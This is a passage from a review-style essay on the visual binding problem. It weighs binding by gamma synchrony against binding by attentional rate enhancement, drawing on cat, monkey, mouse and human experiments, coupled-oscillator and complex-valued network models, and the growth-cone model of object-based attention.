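Regularities help, as Treisman's participants showed when they expected a carrot and a lake, but they cannot settle every ordinary case. Scholte and de Haan introduce the binding problem with a red car and a blue bicycle, and a blue car and a red bicycle would be just as natural. The same is true of clothes, cups, book covers and most other manufactured things. Binding errors also don't require brief exposure, since R.M. exchanged the colours of letters even when he could look at them for ten seconds.

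Arnold adds illusions that healthy people see with longer viewing. In one, the red dots in the middle of a display move one way and the green dots move the other way, while the dots at the edges have the opposite pairing. People who look near the centre can see all the red dots moving together, so at the edges they pair red with the direction in which the green dots are moving. Another display rotates back and forth and changes colour halfway through each turn. Green is present for equal parts of the clockwise and anticlockwise turns, but people report that the display is mainly green while it turns clockwise. They pair each colour with motion that came slightly earlier. Researchers disagree about the cause, and these displays are as artificial as coloured letters, but they show that people can consistently pair colour with the wrong motion without a second task or a flash.

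### The exchange with Roelfsema and Serre

Roelfsema and the computational neuroscientist Thomas Serre answered Scholte and de Haan in a letter, *Feature binding in biological and artificial vision*, which appeared online in September 2025 and in print in March 2026. According to Scholte and de Haan, its thesis is that seeing coherent objects generally requires binding across segregated maps. Roelfsema's own position does not require the maps to be strictly segregated, since he allows for neurons that respond to conjunctions of features in his 2023 review. He argues there that attention binds an object's features as a rise in firing rate spreads through the object's representation.

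Serre's earlier work gives a reason to doubt the argument from deep networks. In a talk, *Feedforward and feedback processes in visual recognition*, he described convolutional networks that pass signals only forward. They matched or surpassed people at some recognition tasks but had limited success with simple-looking problems of spatial relations, similarity and incremental grouping (working out step by step which parts belong together). A network that names objects accurately may therefore still be unable to keep track of what belongs to what.

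Separate pathways may also help more with some attributes than with others. In Sereno and Han's networks, the benefit of separation grew when an attribute had more classes or required finer discrimination. A brain under similar pressure might process some attributes largely separately and others together.

Scholte and de Haan (2026) replied in a second letter, also titled *Beyond binding*, which described their position as "specialization without segregation". They argue that a patch of cortex can respond most strongly to colour while still carrying information about form, so specialisation amplifies some features without excluding others. Some patches of V4 favour colour and others favour form, but both kinds carry information about position and contour. MT is strongly tuned to motion but also responds to depth.

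The letter concedes more than the 2025 article did. It accepts that attention, grouping and feedback are necessary when objects overlap, when a scene is cluttered or camouflaged, when edges differ in colour but not brightness, and when a task requires judging a relation, such as whose hand is in view. Computer models suggest how feedback could help in such cases. Salehi, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling attention and binding in the brain through bidirectional recurrent gating*, built a network whose later stages repeatedly adjust its earlier ones. It identified 99% of digits that lay on a moving pattern and were partly hidden behind another.

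The two sides still disagree about ordinary viewing, in which familiar regularities hold. Scholte and de Haan argue that the first forward pass of signals through the visual system already makes many conjunctions available, and that attention only sharpens them. As evidence, they note that people detect objects in natural scenes within about 100 ms. According to Scholte and de Haan, Roelfsema and Serre think binding is part of ordinary object perception too.

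Fast recognition is weaker evidence that vision can do without binding than it seems. A person can detect a face or an animal in a tenth of a second without working out which of two coats is red. Most of the examples on Scholte and de Haan's side involve recognising a familiar kind of thing, which seldom requires working out which features belong to which of several objects.

Some of the disagreement is about what "binding" means. Scholte and de Haan reserve explicit binding for an operation that joins separate stores, and call conjunctions that can be read directly from a population implicit composition. If binding means representing which features belong to which object, both count as binding. According to Wyatte (2012), VanRullen had already drawn a similar distinction in 2009 between two types of binding, one of them an "on-demand" process for arbitrary conjunctions. In the symposium,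 the philosopher Jake Quilty-Dunn argues that vision builds several redundant representations of the same conjunction. On this account, those that attribute features to objects are useful for verbal report, while others serve processes inside vision, such as summarising a whole group of items.

### Colour and form in the same regions

Scholte and de Haan propose a test of their view that specialisation is only amplification. If they are right, researchers should be able to decode several features from every supposedly specialised patch. Decoding a feature means predicting it from recorded activity, usually with a small statistical model. At the symposium, JohnMark Taylor and Yaoda Xu presented a version of this test, in which they used fMRI to look for colour and form along the ventral pathway, the chain of areas that supports object recognition.

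With artificial stimuli, they could decode both features in every region except a colour-sensitive one in front of V4, even in regions they had selected for sensitivity to only one of the two. The result favours Scholte and de Haan on anatomy. But the regions generally carried information about colour and about form without carrying information about particular conjunctions of them. This is the additive neuron's problem at the scale of a whole region, so success on the proposed test would not show that vision has bound the features. Huang, Li and colleagues make the same distinction for artificial networks in *The Binding Problem in Vision Models*, where decoding each feature does not establish that the network represents which features go together.

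In the convolutional networks that Taylor and Xu studied, by contrast, the coding of colour and form became increasingly conjunctive through the layers. The networks therefore come closer than the human recordings to the organisation that Scholte and de Haan propose for the brain, which weakens the inference from networks to brains.

The brain could still have conjunction cells that fMRI fails to detect. Each fMRI measurement pools the activity of a very large number of neurons, so the signals from conjunction cells with different preferences could cancel out if the cells lie close together. *Early visual cortex stores binding information in working memory* (Zier, 2026), a conference abstract from April 2026, suggests that binding information may be detectable in early visual cortex. Zier scanned 20 people in four sessions each while they memorised two objects made of two features. Scholte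 and de Haan could also reply that arbitrary pairings are the wrong ones to test, because the cortex would have learned joint codes only for natural pairings. Comparing familiar pairings, such as a yellow banana beside a red strawberry, with the same colours exchanged would test this directly.

The four units would be just as ambiguous if they sat side by side in the cortex. But units that each respond to one feature at one place in the visual field can keep any number of objects apart, as long as no two occupy the same place. For eight kinds of feature, ten values of each and 1,000 places, this code takes 80,000 units. Early visual areas come close to such a code, but colour and shape are still in different units, so a later stage that has to identify the red square must match their places. Before larger receptive fields blur those places together, the brain must either form responses to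 conjunctions of features or mark in some other way which signals come from the same object.

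## Binding by synchronous firing

The timing of neural signals could mark which features come from the same object. Two neurons with the same firing rate may fire at the same moments or at different ones, so timing can carry information that firing rates do not. Von der Malsburg's 1981 theory used this information for binding. As Shadlen and Movshon describe the theory in *Synchrony Unbound* (1999), a neuron's firing rate indicates how well a stimulus matches the neuron's preferred feature, and its synchrony with other neurons indicates which group it belongs to. The neurophysiologist Wolf Singer and his colleagues developed the theory into the hypothesis of binding by synchrony, which holds that neurons responding to features of one object fire together, to within a few milliseconds, while neurons responding to another object fire at other moments.

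If a red square and a blue circle were in view, the neurons for red and square would fire together, and those for blue and circle would fire together a few milliseconds later. If the objects swapped colours, the neuron for red would fire with the one for circle instead. Only the timing would differ between the two scenes, since the same four neurons would be active at the same rates in both. The brain would not need a new neuron to represent a purple banana, because the existing neurons for purple and for banana shapes could synchronise when one appeared.

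Singer (2021), in *Recurrent dynamics in the cerebral cortex*, argues that raised firing rates would bind features less well than synchrony. If the neurons responding to two objects all fired faster, their rates would not show which neurons belonged to which object. A high rate is also ambiguous because it may only reflect a strong stimulus or one the neuron is tuned to.

### How many objects fit into one cycle

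Early experiments linked synchrony to the gamma rhythm, rhythmic neural activity at about 30 to 80 cycles a second (Hz). At 40 Hz, one cycle lasts 1,000/40 = 25 ms. If the neurons for each object fire together once per cycle, within a window of *w* milliseconds, at most 25/*w* objects fit into a cycle. Windows of 5 ms leave room for five objects, and windows of 10 ms for only two. Faster rhythms leave room for fewer objects. With 5 ms windows, six fit into a cycle at 30 Hz but only two at 80 Hz.

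Shadlen and Movshon consider this a meagre gain, but even five windows would remove most of the ambiguity. If six objects all differ in colour and shape, working out which colour goes with which shape takes about 9.5 bits of extra information without the windows. With five windows, if only two objects have to share one, it takes just 1 bit.

Precision is a bigger difficulty. Von der Malsburg suggested a window of about 3 ms, which would allow eight groups at 40 Hz. But most experiments report synchrony within 10 to 20 ms, and some count coincidences spread over 50 ms or more, which is two cycles at that frequency. Singer replies that synchrony doesn't depend on a sustained rhythm. In awake animals it tends to come in short bouts at irregular intervals, sometimes with a few cycles of oscillation. Without a regular cycle, the limit of five no longer applies, but some other mechanism has to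 stop the groups from firing at the same time.

### Objects that share a feature

Suppose a red square and a red circle are in view and a single neuron responds to red. The neurons for square and circle fire at different points in each cycle, so if the neuron for red fires only once per cycle, it can't be synchronous with both. If it fires with the neuron for square, the circle is left without a colour. If it fires halfway between the two, red is linked to neither shape.

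One reply is that a neuron that responds to red could fire twice per cycle, once with each object's group. At 40 Hz it would have to fire 80 times a second, and Singer himself notes that cortical neurons have low firing rates. Alternatively, the neuron could join the two groups in turn. Von der Malsburg proposed temporary groups, with a cell belonging to one at one moment and to another the next. Taking turns works at lower firing rates, but a later stage would need several cycles to detect that both objects are red.

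The visual cortex also has many neurons that respond to red, with receptive fields in different places. Those that cover the square can join one group and those that cover the circle the other. This answers the objection in early visual areas, although the objects are then distinguished in large part by location. At later stages, where the same neurons respond to both objects, they would still have to fire in both windows or take turns.

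### Reading the signal

Synchrony is useful only if other neurons respond to it differently from ordinary firing. Shadlen and Movshon calculate how often pulses coincide by chance. Suppose a neuron receives input from ten others, each firing at random 10 times a second. Together they deliver 100 pulses a second, or an average of 0.5 in any 5 ms. The probability that at least three more pulses arrive within 5 ms of a given pulse is

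1 − e<sup>−0.5</sup>(1 + 0.5 + 0.5²/2) ≈ 0.014

Four pulses would therefore coincide by chance only about 1.4 times a second, so a coincidence would be a usable signal. But a cortical neuron has 3,000 to 10,000 inputs and receives several hundred excitatory pulses for each pulse it fires. If it receives 300 pulses for each one it fires, and fires 20 times a second, about 30 pulses arrive every 5 ms. Almost every pulse then coincides with others, whether or not they were triggered by the same object.

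A neuron that responded only when a particular group fired together would amount to a conjunction cell, which synchrony was supposed to make unnecessary. Shadlen and Movshon also object that the hypothesis explains how the brain signals a binding but not how it works out which features belong together. Singer replies that the connections between neurons both determine which features belong together and synchronise the neurons that respond to them. Experience strengthens the connections between neurons whose preferred features often occur together, such as segments of a continuous contour, and these neurons then synchronise more readily. This could explain how the brain groups features that usually occur together, but it is less clear how it would pair red with a square and blue with a circle when the opposite pairing is just as common.

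### Evidence from cats

The best known evidence comes from Gray, König, Engel and Singer (1989), who recorded from separate sites in V1 of anaesthetised cats while moving bars of light across the sites' receptive fields. At sites about 7 mm apart, firing was most strongly correlated when one long bar crossed both receptive fields. The correlation was weaker when two short bars moved in the same direction, and weakest when two bars moved in opposite directions. Firing was thus more synchronous when a person would more readily group the stimuli as one object.

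Shadlen and Movshon point out that the 1989 article showed this result for only two of the many pairs of sites studied. The long bar also stimulated neurons in the gap between the two sites, which could have linked their activity without representing a single object. The parts of one object often differ in orientation or local motion, and Gray and colleagues found little or no correlation under those conditions.

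Overlapping bars avoid the problem of the gap. Singer describes experiments in which two contours with different orientations crossed and moved in different directions. The active neurons split into two groups, and each neuron fired in synchrony only with others in its own group. All the neurons raised their firing rates equally, so the rates alone would not have revealed the groups. Castelo-Branco and colleagues later found that neurons in two other visual areas of the cat synchronized more strongly when they responded to the same moving surface than when they responded to different ones.

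Researchers have used binocular rivalry to look for a link between synchrony and what an animal sees. In rivalry, each eye receives a different image, and perception usually alternates between the two. Fries and colleagues (1997) found stronger synchrony among cat neurons responding to the presumably dominant image. However, they established which eye was dominant in separate sessions, with different stimuli, so they did not show that synchrony and perception changed together.

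Laboratories also disagree about how common the rhythm is. Singer's group and some others found oscillating responses in about half of their recordings, but most laboratories found them at only 2 to 5% of sites. Correlations between neurons more than about 2 mm apart rarely occurred without oscillations, so if the lower figure is right, synchrony over such distances would also be rare.

### Tests of grouping in monkeys and people

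Thiele and Stoner (2003) tested the hypothesis with plaids, two overlapping sets of moving stripes. Depending on how transparent the stripes look, people see one surface moving in a single direction or two surfaces sliding over each other. If synchrony binds features, neurons should synchronize more when the stripes appear to form one surface, but Thiele and Stoner did not find this in area MT of awake monkeys. The neurons' preferred directions did change in line with what observers see. This conflicts with the result from cats, although the species and visual areas were different.

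Researchers used a curve-tracing task to test grouping while monkeys were doing it. As Roelfsema describes the task, a monkey looks at a small point connected to one of two curves, mentally follows that curve while ignoring the other, and then moves its eyes to the circle at the far end. To succeed, it must group the segments of the target curve and keep them separate from the other curve. The researchers recorded from V1 neurons whose receptive fields lay on the same curve or on different ones.

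*Synchrony and covariation of firing rates in the primary visual cortex* (2004), a report on recordings from three monkeys during contour grouping, found no gamma synchrony. In two of the monkeys, firing was weakly correlated, with coefficients of around 0.01, and the coincidences were spread over about 100 ms. The third monkey showed no synchrony. The correlations were just as strong between neurons on different curves as between neurons on the same curve, and grouping reduced them with some displays. Firing rates also rose and fell together more slowly, from trial to trial, most strongly when two neurons responded to the same object, but this mainly reflected fluctuations in attention. V1 neurons fired more when they responded to the target curve, which supports a rival account of binding.

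Singer responds to negative results from V1 by arguing that neurons there represent only elementary features, so correlated firing would bind whole objects in higher areas. This does little to explain the curve-tracing results, because joining the segments of a contour is the kind of elementary grouping that Singer assigns to V1.

Distance is a further problem. Roelfsema reports that gamma synchrony falls to zero between neurons more than a few millimetres apart. Yet the head and legs of a giraffe in a picture can activate parts of human V1 that are centimetres apart. Binding colour to motion would also require synchrony between areas, but gamma synchrony between V1 and V2 is weak and occurs only when receptive fields overlap. Pulses in V2 lag behind those in V1 by about 3 ms. If each further stage added the same delay, a signal would fall outside a 5 ms window after two stages.

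Delays do not always prevent synchrony. Singer cites recordings in which neurons on opposite sides of a cat's brain fired together with no lag when a contour crossed the middle of the visual field. Cutting the fibres between the hemispheres eliminated this synchrony. Connections in both directions can therefore compensate for delays under some conditions.

Costa, Duarte and colleagues (2017), in *Interhemispheric Binding of Ambiguous Visual Motion*, looked for the same kind of link in people. Slanted stripes on the left and right of the screen mirrored each other, like the two sides of a roof. Viewers' perception switched between one pattern moving down and two surfaces moving inwards, although the display stayed the same. Because each half of the visual field projects to the opposite side of the brain, seeing a single pattern required combining information across the hemispheres. The 21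 participants saw the single pattern about 77% of the time. EEG showed no difference between the two percepts in gamma synchrony across the hemispheres, but beta activity was stronger when participants saw one pattern, mainly over parietal regions. Electrodes on the scalp can miss synchrony within small groups of neurons, so this is evidence only against widespread gamma synchrony.

In some recordings, neurons fire more synchronously when they respond to the same object, but the synchrony is loose. *Disinhibitory circuit mediated by connections from vasoactive intestinal polypeptide to somatostatin interneurons*, a modelling study, cites recordings of neurons whose response to an edge depends on which side the object is on. Pairs of these neurons became more synchronous when they responded to a common object, on a scale of tens of milliseconds. Attention to the object made them less synchronous.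 This timing is too coarse to separate several windows within a 25 ms cycle, and the effect of attention is hard to reconcile with the idea that synchrony binds attended objects.

A memory experiment by Siegel and colleagues, described by Roelfsema, gives some support to the idea that the brain represents separate objects at separate phases. Monkeys remembered two items, and activity in their prefrontal cortex carried the most information about each item at a slightly different phase, with a gap of about 5 ms. But the best phase had an advantage of only about 7% over the worst, and both items could be decoded at any phase with more than 90% of the maximum accuracy. A processing stage that read out only one phase would therefore get information about both items.

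### Stimulating neurons directly

All these experiments measured synchrony without controlling it. Histed and Maunsell controlled it in mice, using V1 neurons that fire when light shines on them. A strong 3 ms flash made many neurons fire in a burst, while a weak 100 ms flash with the same total energy produced about the same number of spikes, spread over a longer time. The mice had to report when they detected the stimulation, and they did equally well with either flash. Pulsing the light at gamma frequencies made no difference either.

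This result contradicts the assumption that pulses have more effect on later neurons when they arrive together, at least over intervals of up to 100 ms. It is weaker evidence about binding, because the mice only had to detect that something had happened, and the total number of pulses is enough for that. A more direct test would be to stimulate two groups of neurons in or out of phase and have the animal report which features belonged to the same object.

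### Coupled oscillators and texture perception

The gamma rhythm's frequency varies with the stimulus, and its synchrony fades with distance. Critics took both properties as evidence against binding by synchrony, but Karimian, Roberts and colleagues (2026) argue in *Principles of gamma synchrony predict figure–ground perception in texture stimuli* that these properties could help the visual system separate a figure from its background.

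Their argument rests on the theory of weakly coupled oscillators. An oscillator here stands for a group of neurons with a rhythm of its own. The difference between two oscillators' natural frequencies is called detuning, and the strength of their influence on each other is called coupling. In the model, the phase *θ*<sub>*i*</sub> of oscillator *i* changes according to

d*θ*<sub>*i*</sub>/d*t* = *ω*<sub>*i*</sub> + (1/*N*) Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *K*<sub>*ij*</sub> sin(*θ*<sub>*j*</sub> − *θ*<sub>*i*</sub>)

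where *ω*<sub>*i*</sub> is its natural frequency, *K*<sub>*ij*</sub> is its coupling to oscillator *j*, and *N* is the number of oscillators. For two oscillators with equal coupling *K* and detuning Δ*ω*, the phase difference *φ* changes at the rate Δ*ω* − *K* sin *φ*. It can settle only if this rate reaches zero, and because a sine never exceeds 1, that requires the detuning to be no larger than *K*.

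For example, if the coupling is equivalent to 5 Hz, oscillators at 40 and 43 Hz lock together, with one about 2.5 ms ahead of the other, but oscillators at 40 and 46 Hz never lock. With stronger coupling, oscillators can lock despite a larger difference in frequency, or detuning, so a graph of coupling strength against detuning contains a triangular region of synchrony, known as an Arnold tongue.

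In V1, higher contrast produces a faster gamma rhythm, and nearby neurons are more strongly connected. Neurons responding to nearby patches of similar contrast should therefore synchronise most easily. Karimian and colleagues tested whether people also find such patches easiest to group. Eight observers viewed a screen filled with small striped rings of varying contrast. Within a rectangle in one quadrant, the rings varied less in contrast than those in the background but had the same average contrast. Observers had up to one second to decide whether the rectangle was horizontal or vertical, while keeping their eyes on a central point.

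The experiment combined five ranges of contrast with five spacings between rings, which gave 25 conditions. Each observer completed 30 trials per condition in each session, or 750 trials per session. All eight observers did eight training sessions and a ninth session with the rectangle in the opposite quadrant, for a total of 54,000 trials.

Karimian and colleagues fed the same textures to a model with 400 oscillators. They used earlier recordings in macaques to set the strength of the model's coupling and how quickly it weakened with distance, instead of adjusting these values to fit the observers' answers. They measured synchrony on a scale that reaches 1 when all oscillators have the same phase.

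The results are odds ratios. An observer who is right 75% of the time has odds of 3 to 1, and an odds ratio of 0.56 would reduce those odds to 1.68 to 1, or 63% correct. The last column of the table shows the converted percentage for each predictor.

| Increase of one standard deviation in | Odds ratio (95% interval) | Accuracy, starting from 75% |
|---|---|---|
| Range of contrasts in the figure | 0.56 (0.41 to 0.74) | 63% |
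| Spacing between rings | 0.77 (0.67 to 0.88) | 70% |
| Synchrony in the model | 2.19 (1.38 to 3.33) | 87% |
| Average firing rate in the figure, in the model | 1.07 (0.98 to 1.18) | 76% |
| Firing rate in the figure minus background, in the model | 0.58 (0.46 to 0.73) | 64% |

Observers were at least 75% accurate in a roughly triangular region of the 25 conditions, much like the region of synchrony in the model. But synchrony is not needed to explain why accuracy fell as the range of contrasts and the spacing increased. At the widest range of contrasts, the figure had the same range as the background, so no observer could have identified it by contrast. Wider spacing left fewer rings in the figure, and so fewer contrasts to compare by any method. Increasing the spacing by half divides the number of rings in a given area by 1.5² = 2.25. The evidence for synchrony therefore depends on how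 closely the model matches the whole pattern of accuracy.

Karimian and colleagues compared synchrony with two measures based on firing rates in the model. Synchrony predicted new answers much better than the average firing rate in the figure did. Its advantage over the difference in firing rate between figure and background was smaller, about 19 units of predictive accuracy with a standard error of about 14, which favours synchrony but not decisively. The model's firing rates were stand-ins derived from the oscillators' frequencies, and they lacked the feedback that Roelfsema's account relies on, so the comparison did not test that account.

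Karimian and colleagues also tested whether the model could predict the effects of training. Observers improved over the eight sessions, then fell back to about the level of their second session when the rectangle moved to the opposite quadrant. In the model, oscillators that synchronised on trials likely to be answered correctly became more strongly coupled. The researchers set the learning parameters from the first two sessions of seven observers and predicted the eighth observer's later sessions. The predictions reached 89% of the highest correlation that differences between observers allowed, and 79% on a stricter measure of overlap. Firing-rate measures could not explain the improvement in this model, because they do not depend on coupling.

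Karimian and colleagues measured behaviour and simulated synchrony, but did not record from any neurons. In the reviews published with their article, one reviewer wrote that the match between model and behaviour was meaningful but "not a demonstration of mechanism". The other pointed out that the same visual features determined both the model's synchrony and the difficulty of the task. Karimian and colleagues agreed that the two were too closely related to separate statistically, and described synchrony as a viable mechanism, not the only one.

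The task also tested segmentation, since observers had to find one figure against a background. They never had to decide which of two objects had which colour, and the model never had to keep two figures at different phases. The results weaken the objection that synchrony depends too much on the stimulus to help group neighbouring elements, but they do not show how synchrony could link colour in one brain area with motion in another.

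### Phase in artificial networks

Engineers can build a phase code into an artificial network by making each unit's activity a complex number, which can be pictured as an arrow. The arrow's length represents how strongly a feature is present, and its direction, or phase, represents which object the feature belongs to. If a red square has a phase of 0° and a blue circle has a phase of 180°, the units for red, blue, square and circle have the values (1, −1, 1, −1). A red circle at 0° and a blue square at 180° give (1, −1, −1, 1), so the network can tell the two scenes apart. Shared features are still a problem if a single unit detects a feature across the whole scene. With a red square at 0° and a red circle at 180°, the unit for red receives 1 and −1, which cancel out.

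In *Complex-Valued Autoencoders for Object Discovery*, Löwe and colleagues (2022) trained such a network to compress and reproduce greyscale images of a few simple shapes. Each unit's response depends on the average of two quantities, the length of the sum of its input arrows and the sum of their individual lengths. Two inputs of length 1 give an average of 2 when they point the same way, but only 1 when they point in opposite directions. Inputs with matching phases therefore have more influence, but the others still contribute. Pixels of the same shape came to have similar phases, although the training used no labels showing which pixels belonged to which shape.

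A single angle can separate only a limited number of objects, as can a gamma cycle. *Rotating Features for Object Discovery* (2023), also by Löwe and colleagues, replaces the angle with a direction in a space of more dimensions. A ten-dimensional space has ten perpendicular directions, compared with two in a plane. The added dimensions helped the network separate the objects in images with ten simple shapes. The method also worked on photographs when the network started from features that another vision model had learned. The capacity calculation for the brain does not apply to these networks, because they do not have to fit all the objects into a 25 ms cycle.

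Other networks use the equation for coupled oscillators directly. In *Artificial Kuramoto Oscillatory Neurons* (2024), Miyato and colleagues replaced ordinary units with rotating ones and trained the strength of the coupling between them. Their networks separated objects in photographs and solved Sudoku puzzles, and the Sudoku results improved when the oscillators ran for more steps than in training. This suggests that synchronisation can help with relations other than those between parts of an image, and some models of reasoning use synchrony in a similar way.

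Researchers often find the objects in these networks by sorting the phases with a separate algorithm, which leaves open whether the network itself can use the phases. Muzellec, Alamia, Serre and VanRullen tested this by training networks to name several digits in one image, including digits that overlapped. Networks whose phases synchronised through coupled oscillators were more accurate than both ordinary networks and networks that had phases but no such synchronisation.

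## Binding by raising the firing rate of one object's features

Roelfsema's alternative to synchrony, binding by rate enhancement, relies on neurons' firing rates rather than the timing of their pulses. In this account, a neuron's firing rate first depends on how well the stimulus matches the neuron's preferred feature. A moment later, the rate rises further if the feature belongs to the object the observer has selected.

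Suppose the neurons for red, blue, square and circle each fire 20 times a second when a red square and a blue circle appear. If the observer selects the square and this raises the firing rates for its features by 40%, the four rates become (28, 20, 28, 20). If the objects swap colours and the observer again selects the square, the rates become (20, 28, 28, 20), so a later stage now receives different rates for the two scenes. Shared features cause less trouble than they do for synchrony. If a red square and a red circle appear, the neuron for red fires faster along with the neuron for square, and later along with the neuron for circle, so it never has to belong to two groups at once.

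### A fast pass and a slower spread

Roelfsema divides the processing of a new image into two phases. In the first, signals travel forward from lower to higher areas, which takes about 100 ms. They activate neurons for single features and neurons for ready-made conjunctions, such as red vertical lines or zebras. Roelfsema calls these conjunctions base groupings. A zebra neuron responds to a typical arrangement of head, legs, trunk and stripes, and many different pictures can activate it, so its activity does not show which lines in a particular picture belong to the zebra.

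The second phase, incremental grouping, lasts another 100 to 300 ms. Feedback connections from higher to lower areas, and horizontal connections between neurons in the same area, raise the firing of neurons that respond to the selected object. For example, someone looking for a square keeps that shape in memory, and feedback raises the firing of neurons in lower areas whose receptive fields lie on the square. Their stronger signals can then raise the firing of neurons in higher areas that respond to the square's other features, including its colour.

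In this example, location still links the features, as in feature-integration theory, but the enhancement follows the object's outline instead of filling a spotlight. Psychologists call this object-based attention because it selects a whole object with all its features. People can use it to attend to one of two overlapping objects.

### Telling a raised rate from a strong stimulus

Singer's objection that a high firing rate may only reflect a strong stimulus applies to this scheme. A neuron might fire 28 times a second in response to either a faint line that is attended or a high-contrast line that is ignored.

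Roelfsema answers that attention affects some neurons much more than others. Suppose one of two neighbouring neurons responds only to contrast and the other responds to both contrast and attention. An ignored bright line makes both fire 28 times a second. An attended faint line makes the first fire 20 times a second and the second 28. A reader neuron that the second neuron excites and the first inhibits would receive a net signal of 0 for the ignored line and 8 for the attended one. If attention multiplies firing rates, the net signal is larger for bright attended lines than for faint attended ones, but it is zero for any ignored line.

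In V1, attention raises the firing rates of some neurons and hardly affects others. The increase is strongest in the superficial and deep layers and weakest in layer 4, which receives input from the eyes by way of the thalamus. While monkeys traced curves, the neurons that attention hardly affected represented a curve's contrast reliably, and researchers could decode contrast and attention separately from the whole population. V1 activity therefore contains the information needed to separate the two signals, but successful decoding does not show that other neurons separate them by comparing the two kinds of neuron.

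### Enhancement along curves and inside figures

In the curve-tracing task, V1 neurons at the start of the target curve raise their firing first, and those further along follow. *How the visual brain can learn to parse images* (Mollard, Bohte and Roelfsema, 2026) describes a version in which the target curve passed close to the distractor at one point. Narrowing this gap delayed the increase in firing for neurons beyond the gap but not for those before it. A signal that travels along the curve and slows down near the distractor would produce this pattern, but an overall increase in alertness would not.

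During curve tracing, the firing-rate enhancement occurred almost simultaneously in V1, V4 and the frontal eye fields, which help to plan eye movements. In a search task, it appeared in the frontal eye fields before V4, probably because the frontal cortex held the memory of the target. Enhancement across distant areas matters for the theory because gamma synchrony is weak over such distances.

V1 neurons also fire more when their receptive fields lie on a figure than when they lie on the background, even if the image inside the receptive field is identical. This effect, called figure-ground modulation, occurs across the whole figure and stops just outside the edge. With a U-shaped figure, for example, the extra firing is absent between the legs.

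Figure-ground modulation develops late. According to *Need for cross-level iterative re-entry in models of visual processing*, V1 neurons in monkeys responded to the orientation of line segments about 40 ms after a textured square appeared, to the square's boundaries at about 80 ms, and to the figure as a whole at about 120 ms. Removing higher visual areas abolished the last response but left the other two intact, so the enhancement inside the figure appears to depend on feedback.

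### Silencing the late response

Kirchberger, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021), in *The essential role of recurrent processing for figure-ground perception in mice*, tested whether perception needs the late response. Mice had to detect either a striped grating on a grey background or a figure whose texture differed from a textured background. The researchers used light to silence V1 in both hemispheres at various delays after the image appeared. The mice did badly at both tasks when V1 was silenced almost immediately, but when it was silenced just after the first response, they could still detect the gratings but not the textured figures.

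In the same experiment, silencing higher visual areas reduced figure-ground modulation in V1, as did silencing VIP neurons, a class of inhibitory cells. VIP neurons inhibit another class, the somatostatin neurons, which in turn inhibit excitatory pyramidal cells. Activating VIP neurons therefore releases pyramidal cells from inhibition.

This is stronger evidence than a correlation, but silencing V1 removed all its late activity, including the ordinary responses to texture. The result shows that the mice needed late activity in V1, not that they used the difference in firing rate between figure and background. They may have needed it because textured figures take longer to judge. In *Multisensory task demands temporally extend the causal requirement for visual cortex in perception*, when V1 was silenced from 200 ms after a stimulus change, mice performed worse only in sessions in which they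 reacted slowly.

Mice may also be a poor guide to how primates separate objects. Luongo, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Mice and primates use distinct strategies for visual segmentation*, used figures with the same kind of random texture as the background, so that only their motion set them apart. Two macaques scored above 90% in their first session, while mice reached only about 71% after 13 days. Three mice learned the task through more gradual training, but they had memorised the patterns, since they fell to 60% when the textures were new and still scored 87% when nothing moved. Mice did generalise when the stripes of the figure and the background had different orientations, so Kirchberger and colleagues may have studied how mice detect texture differences more than how they separate objects.

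Experiments on monkeys have begun to fill this gap. In *Suppressing feedback signals to visual cortex abolishes attentional modulation*, researchers silenced the V1 endings of fibres from V4 while monkeys attended to a place. V1 neurons then responded less strongly and encoded the stimuli less accurately. Xin, Yan and Li (2025) describe most earlier evidence about feedback in grouping as indirect. In *A central and unified role of corticocortical feedback in parsing visual scenes*, they report that several kinds of figure-ground perception depend on feedback, through separate facilitating and inhibiting signals.

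### The growth-cone model

If enhancement spreads through an object, people should take longer to decide that two points belong to the same object when the signal has further to travel. In *Serial grouping of 2D-image regions with object-based attention in humans*, Jeurissen, Self and Roelfsema (2016) tested the more specific prediction that the signal spreads more slowly through narrow regions, where only neurons with small receptive fields can pass it on without crossing the object's edge. In wide regions, neurons with large receptive fields can pass it on in bigger steps.

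Their growth-cone model represents each step by the largest circle that fits inside the object at that point. The predicted response time is

RT = *a* + *C* ∫ d*s*/*d*(*s*)

where *a* is the time for everything else, *s* is the distance along the quickest path between the two points, and *d*(*s*) is the diameter of the circle at each place on the path. The integral is roughly the number of circles needed to connect the points, and *C* is the time per circle. At 24 ms per circle, for instance, a path of 8 degrees of visual angle takes 48 ms through a region 4 degrees wide and 96 ms through one 2 degrees wide. Doubling the size of the whole picture doubles both *s* and *d*, so the predicted time stays the same. This fits the finding that viewing distance has little effect on how long people take to trace a curve.

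In one experiment, 20 participants kept their eyes on a dot in one of two adjoining wedges and judged whether a second dot was in the same wedge. The second dot was always the same distance away. Participants responded faster when it was near the middle of a wedge than when it was near an edge. The model explained 86% of the variation in average response times between positions. Participants were not slower near the edges when they only had to report the second dot's colour, so the dots there were not just harder to see.

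Another experiment used drawings of pairs of animals or vehicles. For scrambled drawings that were hard to recognise, the growth-cone model's predictions correlated with response times at *r* = 0.76, explaining 58% of the variation. A model in which the signal spreads at a fixed speed reached only *r* = 0.36. The growth-cone model explained 41% of the variation for recognisable outlines, and did no better than the other models for detailed cartoons and colour photographs. It used only the objects' outlines, ignoring internal lines, colour and texture. Recognition may also provide shortcuts, since someone who knows what a lemur looks like can connect its tail to its body without tracing the route between them.

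To check that attention itself was spreading, Jeurissen and colleagues flashed a cue at one end of a bar and measured how quickly 11 participants detected a dot at the other end, compared with a dot equally far away on another bar. The advantage for the cued bar peaked after 344 ms when the bars were broad and after 463 ms when they were narrow. In the model, the path took an estimated 3.3 circles in a broad bar and 7.2 in a narrow one. The extra 3.9 circles therefore took 119 ms, or about 31 ms per circle, which is close to the 22 and 24 ms from the other experiments.

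The neural network built by Mollard and colleagues shows how a brain might learn this. Some of its units spread the enhancement. Others, called gating units, do not carry the enhancement but allow it to spread only where a receptive field contains part of a single object. The network learned from rewards for correct choices on curves 3 to 7 pixels long, and then traced 30-pixel curves without error. After some retraining, it explained 55% of the variation in people's response times to the scrambled drawings, out of a possible 67% given inconsistencies in the data. For object shapes taken from natural photographs, it explained 15% out of a possible 24%. The researchers had trained the gating units beforehand to recognise where to allow spreading, so the network did not learn on its own where one object ends and another begins.

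### One object at a time

Binding by rate enhancement works for only one object at a time because, as Singer objected, raising the rates for two objects together would again make it ambiguous which features belong to which object. In principle the brain could use a different rate for each object, such as 24 pulses a second for one and 28 for another, but Roelfsema finds it hard to see how a later stage could pick out the group with the second-highest rate. Houtkamp and Roelfsema found that people who had to trace several curves also traced only one at a time.

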